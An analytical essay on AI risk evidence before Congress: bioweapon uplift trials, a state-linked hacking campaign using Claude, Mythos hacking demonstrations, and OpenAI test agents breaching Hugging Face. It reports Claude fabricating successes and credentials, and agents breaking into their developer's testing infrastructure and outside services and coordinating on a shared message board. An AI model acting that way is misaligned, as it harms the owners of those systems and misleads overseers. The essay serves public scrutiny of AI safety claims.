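Whether a biological attack occurs would be a poor test of Amodei's forecast. The forecast applied only if developers failed to put appropriate safeguards in place, and Anthropic has since added some. Biological attacks are also very rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database with only 36 of them among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. That is less than one a year, so no attack in 2026 would be unsurprising even if Amodei was right.

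A better question is whether a model without safeguards could help people with no specialist training complete steps they would otherwise fail. Researchers can test this by giving such a model to some people and only the internet to others. The difference between the groups, called uplift, is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it.

Amodei's forecast was about AI filling in all the missing pieces, so uplift alone would not fulfil it. For example, a model that doubled a novice's chances of success from 1% to 2% would not be enough.

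### Two inconclusive trials in 2024

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran their trial for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, using models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Eight specialists in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

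Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not plan such an attack, and none of the plans was good enough to act on.

The study by Mouton and colleagues was a weak test of models without safeguards. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet. An extra team skilled at jailbreaking produced the best plan, but the researchers attributed its quality to the team's careful reading of scientific papers rather than to its chatbot.

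OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, the firm behind Anthropic's 2023 study, wrote the tasks and marked the answers. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI warned that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The experts with GPT-4 also had a special version that answered dangerous questions, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

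Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were more useful as guides to future research than as definitive findings. Both also assessed only written answers. Los Alamos National Laboratory noted this limit of earlier experiments when it announced further work with OpenAI in 2024.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after Amodei's testimony, with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these are meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to make its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) harder to steal. They include automatic filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information.

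Anthropic's policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons of this kind. The company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did. It called the decision precautionary.

Jared Kaplan pointed to uplift trials in which Opus 4 had done significantly better than Google search and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. According to the system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times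 as much. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to be sure. That judgment seems right. The card gives both averages a margin of 13 percentage points, and if these are errors on the averages, the true ratio could in the extreme case be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

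The upper threshold was also a strange choice for this trial. When the internet-only group scores 25%, a perfect score for everyone else is only a fourfold improvement, so no model could have reached five. (Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was out of reach too if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.)

Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's red-teamers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on another. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for the previous model.

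Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether results like these supported the decision. The results probably support a precaution, since unnecessary filters do far less harm than a pandemic. They are much weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast, because being unable to rule out a danger doesn't show that it exists. At OpenAI, too, the head of safety systems expected some successors to the company's o3 model to reach its own high-risk level for biology, Fortune (2025) reported that June.

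### Novices in a real laboratory

Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot in 2024, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, and all the participants did surprisingly well. The company then co-sponsored a larger trial with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit.

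*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial those two organisations funded. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, at the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered. Their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

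Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Some other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

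The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The internet-only group's results also provide some evidence on Amodei's claim that the missing knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks. Five members completed the core tasks, and more than half managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and a real attacker would face problems that the participants did not.

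### A much larger effect on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, the novices with models also outscored the experts, who had no models and at most 30 minutes per question.

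Only ten of the 57 participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them. This controls for differences in ability, but ten people is still a small sample. A few also found some of the questions online.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that people weren't using the models as effectively as they could. It also means that a test of a model alone can overstate how much the model would help a novice.

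### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Models | People | Task | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | From 2023, safeguards on | 12 teams of researchers | Written attack plan | Slightly worse, not significant |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, with a non-refusing version for experts | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | Slightly better, not significant |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, safeguards off | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written weapon plan | 2.53 times the score |
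| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly from 2025, safeguards on | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | Mostly from 2025, filters off | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison, because both trials gave novices models of roughly the same generation. A novice can copy a correct answer into a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. A model can help with all of these tasks, but only if the user knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

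Trained people are better at spotting a model's mistakes, which may be another reason GPT-4 helped the experts in OpenAI's study more than the students. But trained people also know more to begin with, so a model has less to add.

The models also improved a lot between the early trials and the later ones. Anthropic says this is why its written-plan trial found a clear benefit when RAND's had not. RAND later published a more worrying assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Such examples show what a model will tell someone, but not that the person would have failed without it.

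Sample size matters too. Suppose a model doubles novices' chances of finishing a task, from 20% to 40%, and a company tests it with ten people in each group. A typical result would be two successes without the model and four with it. But if the model were useless and six of the 20 people were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the model group 31% of the time, so the company couldn't rule out luck.

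If the model doubled people's chances of success, only about 13% of repeats of this trial would give a statistically significant result, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. In about 22%, the people with the model would do no better than the others. The company would need roughly 70 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues had more than 70 people in each group, but far fewer succeeded than they had expected. They calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but very weak evidence against a moderate one. Small trials can also exaggerate an effect, so Anthropic's figure of 2.53 should be treated with caution too.

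### The models of 2026

By the time Amodei's forecast window closed, the models in the laboratory trial were about a year old. Evidence on their successors comes largely from Anthropic's system cards. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of a virology uplift trial. The control group averaged 0.27 out of 1, and the Mythos Preview group had the highest average, 0.68. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The ratio between the Mythos Preview and control scores is almost the same as in the Opus 4 trial, but the two trials may have used different tasks and marking schemes, so this doesn't show that progress had stopped.

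In June 2026, a month before the window closed, Anthropic said it was treating its new Mythos 5 model as having "CB-1" capabilities, its term for the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

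In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published that September, Anthropic says it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic is less certain in the body, where it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so, and that the new test results suggest Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it. Treating a model as dangerous is different from finding that it is, but a member of Congress who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had confirmed much of Amodei's forecast.

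The tests behind that judgement suggest substantial knowledge. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts average 0.22, and passed Anthropic's 0.80 mark on both long virology tasks. Biology experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with it gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. These ratings are opinions, though, and there was no comparison group using only the internet.

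Anthropic also reports that the model presented guesses as actual figures for yields and doses, and made scaling errors of tenfold or more. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Such errors are a serious obstacle for the novices in Amodei's forecast.

### What outsiders can check

The laboratory trial comes closest of these studies to being published in full. Hong and colleagues registered their design before the participants started and decided how to analyse the results before learning which of them had used a model. They also reported the results task by task, so another laboratory could repeat the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

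OpenAI published raw data from its 2024 trial but withheld the tasks and the marking scheme. RAND printed each team's scores without naming the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues described their methods in detail, but some of their questions came from private collections.

Anthropic still publishes its uplift trials only in summary. The Opus 4 card gives the group sizes, average scores and thresholds, far more than Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, but it leaves out the plans, the marking scheme and each participant's score. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, and says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. Those testers may be able to tell whether the marking was sensible, but a Senate office working from the card cannot.

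Government testing has not filled this gap. Anthropic says it learned a great deal from working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models before release, but its 2025 article on biological risk gives none of their results. The company also keeps private the results of nuclear-risk tests by the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, which gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

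### How far the forecast was right

Taken literally, the forecast had not come true when its window opened. Novices using the best mid-2025 models without safety filters nearly always failed to complete the core laboratory tasks, which were easier than making a weapon. It is less clear whether the forecast had come true by July 2026. The models had improved and Anthropic was more worried, but expert ratings and written tests can't show whether a novice would now succeed in the laboratory. The errors Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 suggest that some pieces were still missing.

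Amodei may still have been right to speak of a substantial risk. He told a podcast in 2023 that it could be 50-50, and an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. His description of the forecast as "a straightforward extrapolation" is harder to defend. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, even though predicting a single experiment with existing models should be easier than predicting the abilities of models that nobody had built, as Amodei was trying to do.

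The forecast is even harder to judge because developers only partly met its condition about safeguards. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. If those models had been able to supply every missing piece, their safeguards might not have stopped them.

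The forecast has held up better as a deadline for action. Amodei urged Congress to have protections ready by 2025 or 2026, and in May 2025 his company, Anthropic, decided that it could no longer safely release its best model without them. Anthropic made both the forecast and that decision, so the decision doesn't independently confirm the forecast. But a senator who had used the forecast in 2023 to argue for early testing would have had a good case, even though the evidence still doesn't show that models can enable novices to make biological weapons.

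## Anthropic's cyber findings in open hearings and private briefings, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to help break into the computers of companies and governments. Anthropic described the campaign at two congressional hearings that December. No victim or government investigator testified at either hearing, though people outside the company could in principle have confirmed much of the story, because an intrusion leaves traces on the victims' machines as well as in the developer's logs.

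### How the espionage report reached Congress

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei asking him to testify. One of the letter's twelve footnotes cites a *Wall Street Journal* article published the day Anthropic released its report, and the other eleven appear to refer to the report itself.

Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified instead, under oath, before two subcommittees on 17 December. According to unnamed sources in Briefly's *Anthropic meets with House Homeland Security behind closed doors*, companies had moved to send lower-level executives to testify and planned to hold largely closed-door roundtables with their leaders later. The House Committee on Homeland Security's official record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes Graham's written testimony and his answers.

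Two weeks earlier, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had described the same campaign to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) cited only Anthropic's own report as evidence for it.

According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The operators had targeted about 30 organisations, and most of the attempts had failed. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

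### Who was behind the campaign

Graham wrote that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. The technical evidence came from the network the operators used to hide themselves. Their targets also matched China's known targets, and they worked Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays.

The network evidence is probably the most important, but Graham gave no details of it. The office hours are weaker evidence, since Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone, and criminals can keep office hours too. The holidays would narrow the possibilities. But China had no public holiday in September 2025, so Anthropic presumably watched the operators for longer than the few weeks Graham described, or linked them to earlier activity. A member who had seen the logs could have asked him which of these Anthropic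 did.

No official testified at the hearing, so the committee had only Anthropic's claim about attribution and a short list of reasons for it. The attribution may well be right. Intelligence agencies could compare the network with others they already knew, and Anthropic had been in touch with the authorities.

### How much of the work Claude did

The most quoted finding was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. Its meaning changed as people repeated it, including in LaCasse's news report *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

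| Source | What the 80 to 90% measures |
|---|---|
| Graham, written testimony | Tasks in this campaign that Claude automated |
| Graham, spoken statement | Work that "previously required humans" |
| Chhabra | "Tactical operations" that Claude carried out independently |
| House Committee on Homeland Security, letter | The "tactical workload" |
| LaCasse | Human tasks needed for an effective cyberattack in general |

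The share of tasks Claude completed can differ from its share of the work. If Claude completed 900 steps that would each take a person one minute, and human operators made 100 decisions that took ten minutes each, Claude would have done 90% of the tasks but only 47% of the work, measured by the time people would have needed. Neither Graham nor Chhabra explained how Anthropic had counted.

The company's logs would also record everything Claude did, but not what the operators did on their own computers or discussed with each other. Graham wrote that the operators had to spend extra time checking Claude's results because Claude often invented them. If much of that checking happened elsewhere, the estimate of Claude's share of the work is probably too high.

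Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Ten of eleven workers is 91%, which is roughly consistent with the other figure and may be the same estimate put another way.

Graham acknowledged that during the campaign Claude reported successes that had not happened, made up login details, needed a human to approve important steps, and used no fundamentally new techniques. Chhabra's written testimony mentioned the human decisions but not the false reports or the familiar techniques. He wrote that the AI had produced "comprehensive documentation of stolen credentials", without mentioning that some of those credentials might not exist.

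### How many break-ins succeeded

Graham told the House that the attackers had extracted sensitive information in "a handful of cases", and in writing he called it "a small number". The committee wrote "several" in its letter. The exact number matters for judging how dangerous the method was, because three successes out of 30 would be a 10% success rate and six would be 20%. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims' names, but it could have given the number without identifying anyone.

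Graham wrote that the targets were "foreign governments and global companies", but Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Some of the global companies may have been American, but Graham did not say so in his testimony or correct either member.

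### Missing technical indicators

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for leaving out technical indicators. These are traces, such as network addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that other defenders can search for in their own records. A company could use them to find out whether the same group had been inside its systems, and they might help a security firm recognise the group from an earlier case.

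Graham's testimony partly answers this criticism. He wrote that Anthropic had collected the indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. Anthropic therefore published the finding in summary and showed some of the evidence privately.

Companies often withhold indicators because attackers can use them to learn which machines to abandon. That reason was weaker by November, since Anthropic had banned the group's accounts weeks earlier and the operators must have known they had been caught. Publication might still have revealed how Anthropic detects misuse.

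Royal Hansen, a Google vice president responsible for security engineering, sat beside Graham. Google also builds leading AI models, so it may have received the indicators. Hansen referred to "the attack described by Anthropic", and nobody asked him whether Google had checked it. He also reported a separate finding that hackers were using malware that calls on language models during live operations. This finding makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

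In June 2026, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, came closer to confirming Anthropic's findings when he told Ogles's subcommittee that state-linked hackers had "already used advanced agents across the attack lifecycle". But Anthropic is one of the forum's six member companies, and Meserole may have been referring to Anthropic's own case.

### What members asked Graham

Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the campaign. Graham said the operators had worked hard to disguise who they were and what they were doing. The two weeks start from the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, so if it missed something earlier, the real delay was longer.

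Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether a human or software had found the attack. Graham said it was both, with automated systems raising an alarm and people then investigating.

Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency, CISA, can see when someone misuses an AI tool in this way. Graham said he was not familiar with that. Josh Brecheen, who chaired the other subcommittee, asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, because he wanted to thank it. Graham could not name one and offered to follow up. The committee that oversees the department finished the hearing without knowing whether anyone there had seen the evidence, including at CISA, which would have been an obvious place to get a second opinion.

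No member asked how Anthropic had arrived at its figure of 80 to 90%, how many break-ins had succeeded or what the network evidence was. Graham answered only one written question afterwards, about quantum computing.

Several questions were about chips instead. Graham and Chhabra had both used the campaign to argue for strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Graham argued that the limits had held back Chinese models, so the hackers had to use an American one, which allowed Anthropic to catch them. Magaziner and Representative Shri Thanedar then criticised President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

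If the attribution is right, the campaign is decent evidence that Chinese operators preferred Claude, but weaker evidence that they had no alternative. They relied on existing techniques and widely available software tools, and Graham himself wrote that many models "could soon be able to conduct such an attack". If so, chip controls might delay when such groups can do without American models, but perhaps not for long.

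### Mythos behind closed doors

Graham also told the subcommittees about his team's tests but gave no scores. He wrote that models had failed at most basic hacking tasks two years earlier and had started to beat humans in some competitions in 2025. Four months after his testimony, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Congress learned about the model mostly in private.

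The public knows about the private briefings from a few news stories. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* and Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) describe a session for House members. Axios reported an earlier one for their staff, and Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) covers briefings for the executive branch.

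| When (2026) | Who heard | Who briefed them | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | House Homeland Security staff | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | An aide's list of topics |
| 7 and 8 May | Chief information officers of federal agencies | Anthropic | The general subject, from unnamed sources |
| 13 May | House Homeland Security members | Graham and Josh Tilstra, from Anthropic's national security policy team | That there was a live demonstration, and some of the topics members raised |
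| By mid-May | Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee | General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing at first, then one sentence from Warner in June |

A committee aide who attended on 13 May said the demonstration had "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal agencies. Members asked whether the government was using Mythos and how the United States could keep its lead in computing power. They also asked about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute over military uses of Claude. No published account mentions a question about how often the model failed.

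Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, later gave more detail about a closed demonstration. Anthropic had asked the model to look for a weakness in a banking system and use it to take money out of the accounts. Mythos did so, then found and repaired the same flaw, according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026), which relied on a Punchbowl News interview. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino said.

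The published account leaves out whether the system was a faithful copy of a real bank's or one Anthropic had built for the demonstration, how many attempts Mythos needed, and whether anyone was defending the system. Real banks have staff and software that watch for unusual withdrawals. Members may have heard these details in the room, but the public can't tell how realistic or representative the demonstration was.

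Garbarino's alarm also doesn't show how much more dangerous Anthropic's most advanced model is than ordinary models with their safeguards removed, since those frighten members too. In April, Axios reported, Representative August Pfluger had called a demonstration of models whose safety limits someone had bypassed "very scary". Another member noted that most of what they had seen was "readily off the shelf".

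### Two versions of a classified test

At a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He gave Rudd as his source.

A US official then gave the Associated Press a more modest account. The official said Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos had been able to exploit them in that time.

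Finding a vulnerability in a system is very different from breaking into it. Rudd may have told Warner something stronger than the official was willing to repeat, or Warner may have summarized a careful briefing badly. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment, so the public had only Warner's second-hand account and an anonymous correction. This was the most important outside test of Mythos to come up in Congress, because government agencies took part and the systems were real, but it was also the hardest for the public to check.

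### Hype, rival models and confirmed fixes

Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, transcribed the open hearing that Ogles held on 4 June, at which Anthropic did not testify. Ogles, who had missed the closed briefing in May, told the audience that the most advanced model "was judged too dangerous to release publicly", but did not say that Anthropic had made that judgement. Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, also started from "recent announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI". Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, had missed the briefing too.

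The witnesses were more measured. Meserole said the latest models were impressive but not "a sudden or discontinuous jump", since forecasts from more than a year earlier had predicted roughly this level of ability. Jack Cable, a security entrepreneur who used to work at CISA, said models like Mythos "aren't just hype" and were starting to rival or exceed humans on security tasks. He also noted that Mythos was finding kinds of flaws that people had known about since 1972.

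A harsher critic, an anonymous person in the industry who had used Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations, told the Washington Examiner that some of the public statements were "exaggerated" (*Security expert*, 2026). He said that nobody could simply order the model to hack into critical systems, and that it was "just a model that can do coding tasks better" than its predecessors. Because he was anonymous, readers can't tell whether he worked for a competitor or how thoroughly he had tested the model.

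His account is compatible with the banking demonstration, because a model might steal from a small test system when told to and still need expert help against a real bank.

More than 100 security specialists made a different criticism in June, when they asked the Trump administration to lift its order barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone to comply. The specialists wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many of them regularly used other models for the same work. They had a reason to play down the danger because they wanted access to a useful tool, but they also had relevant experience. The White House dropped the restrictions at the end of June.

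That criticism mostly weakens the argument for withholding the model, rather than Anthropic's claim about what the model can do. If attackers can already get something similar elsewhere, keeping Mythos from the public protects less software, but the threat to that software is no smaller. Anthropic responds that Glasswing gives companies time to fix their systems before such abilities spread.

The best public evidence comes from software maintainers, who have usually checked the code and agreed that something was wrong before they fix a reported flaw. Mozilla found and fixed 271 issues in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to figures Anthropic gave the Washington Examiner. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can study the repairs. The News International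 also reported that Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaw has its own number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The Firefox comparison is imperfect because Mozilla may have searched for longer the second time or counted less serious flaws. But the first search should have removed some of the easier flaws, which would make the increase more impressive.

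Anthropic's larger totals are harder to interpret. The company said that it and about 50 partners had identified more than 10,000 of the worst vulnerabilities in important software. Cable told the June hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only 6%, or about 90, had been fixed. That is a third of Mozilla's total, so the figures can't all cover the same set of flaws. The 1,500 may be flaws that Anthropic reported to other people's projects, while Mozilla ran its own search.

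Real flaws can go unrepaired because volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software and can't deal with hundreds of reports at once. But until an outsider examines a flaw, the public mostly has the finder's word that it is real and serious. The 6% repair rate also complicates Anthropic's case for Glasswing. It helps explain why defenders needed time, but it also means they had fixed little in the first two months.

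### What private briefings gain and lose

Those unrepaired flaws are the best argument for closed sessions. In private, the company can show members a real flaw in a product, and members can ask which power companies or hospitals use the product. In a classified session, officials can also discuss weaknesses in government systems.

Members may also speak more freely in private. A committee spokesperson said the roundtables with company leaders were private "to allow for more substantive discussions", according to Briefly. That explanation is plausible, though it sounds self-serving. Garbarino said after the demonstration that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on" with AI. Members who don't understand AI need to ask very basic questions, which few politicians like doing on camera. Garbarino told Axios that such meetings help make sure that "Congress is asking the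 right questions".

Nobody can later check what Anthropic said in a private briefing. Graham's December testimony is in print, so a reader can compare his account with Chhabra's and see that Chhabra omitted some of the limitations. Graham's May briefing has no public transcript, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can use the public record to show whether the company overstated something or members exaggerated afterwards. Warner's sentence about classified systems shows how serious this problem can be.

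Members who miss a briefing get less information too. Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat on Ogles's subcommittee, also missed the session on 13 May. Her office told CyberScoop that staff would summarize it for her, so she would get a summary of a demonstration that covered only selected parts of Anthropic's work.

Sitting on the relevant committee does not guarantee clear information either. Rudd had briefed Warner on Mythos by mid-May. In August, Warner and four Democratic colleagues were still pressing the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

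The lack of opposing experts is probably the most serious drawback. Published accounts of the May briefing mention no outside specialist. Someone like Cable could have asked how Anthropic chose the demonstration, whether an older model could have done the same thing, and what happened on the failed attempts. He and Meserole gave members their views in public three weeks later, with no one from Anthropic there to respond. Some members had missed the May briefing.

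A committee could fix much of this without exposing secrets. It could invite one or two independent specialists with security clearances to the closed session, then publish a page describing what the company asked the model to do, what kind of system it attacked, how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. Anthropic could have released those details of the banking demonstration without revealing how to carry out the attack.

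## OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, data and code. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.) When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such incidents that September, the witness who described OpenAI's internal records was Chris Painter, the president of METR, an outside evaluator. METR had sent people to OpenAI's offices to read records that OpenAI provided, about dates that OpenAI had chosen.

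### Six weeks of disclosures

The public first learned of the breach on 16 July from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found that an autonomous AI system had gained access to part of its infrastructure, some internal datasets and several credentials. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, but they didn't know whose model was responsible. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

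On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It called these findings preliminary. It also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That may be true, but the statement omits the timing. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, dates OpenAI's discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public notice. According to The Record, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

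Disclosures over the next two weeks showed that the incident was larger. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, and OpenAI added seven points to its own post, Fortune (2026) reported. One was that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. On 5 August, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents had exploited a weakness in the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). They also disclosed that the agents had coordinated through a shared message board.

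Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's had 37 pages, and the one by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and that the work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of their work did not cover confirming anything in it, so their report is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

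CyberScoop quoted one of the more reassuring findings in OpenAI's report, that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Like the 82% improvement that Altman cited for GPT-4, this figure means little without the starting rate. A fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave 50 intrusive agents in every 10,000, while a fall from 1% to 0.01% would leave one.

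### What METR and Redwood received

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They describe their terms at length in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

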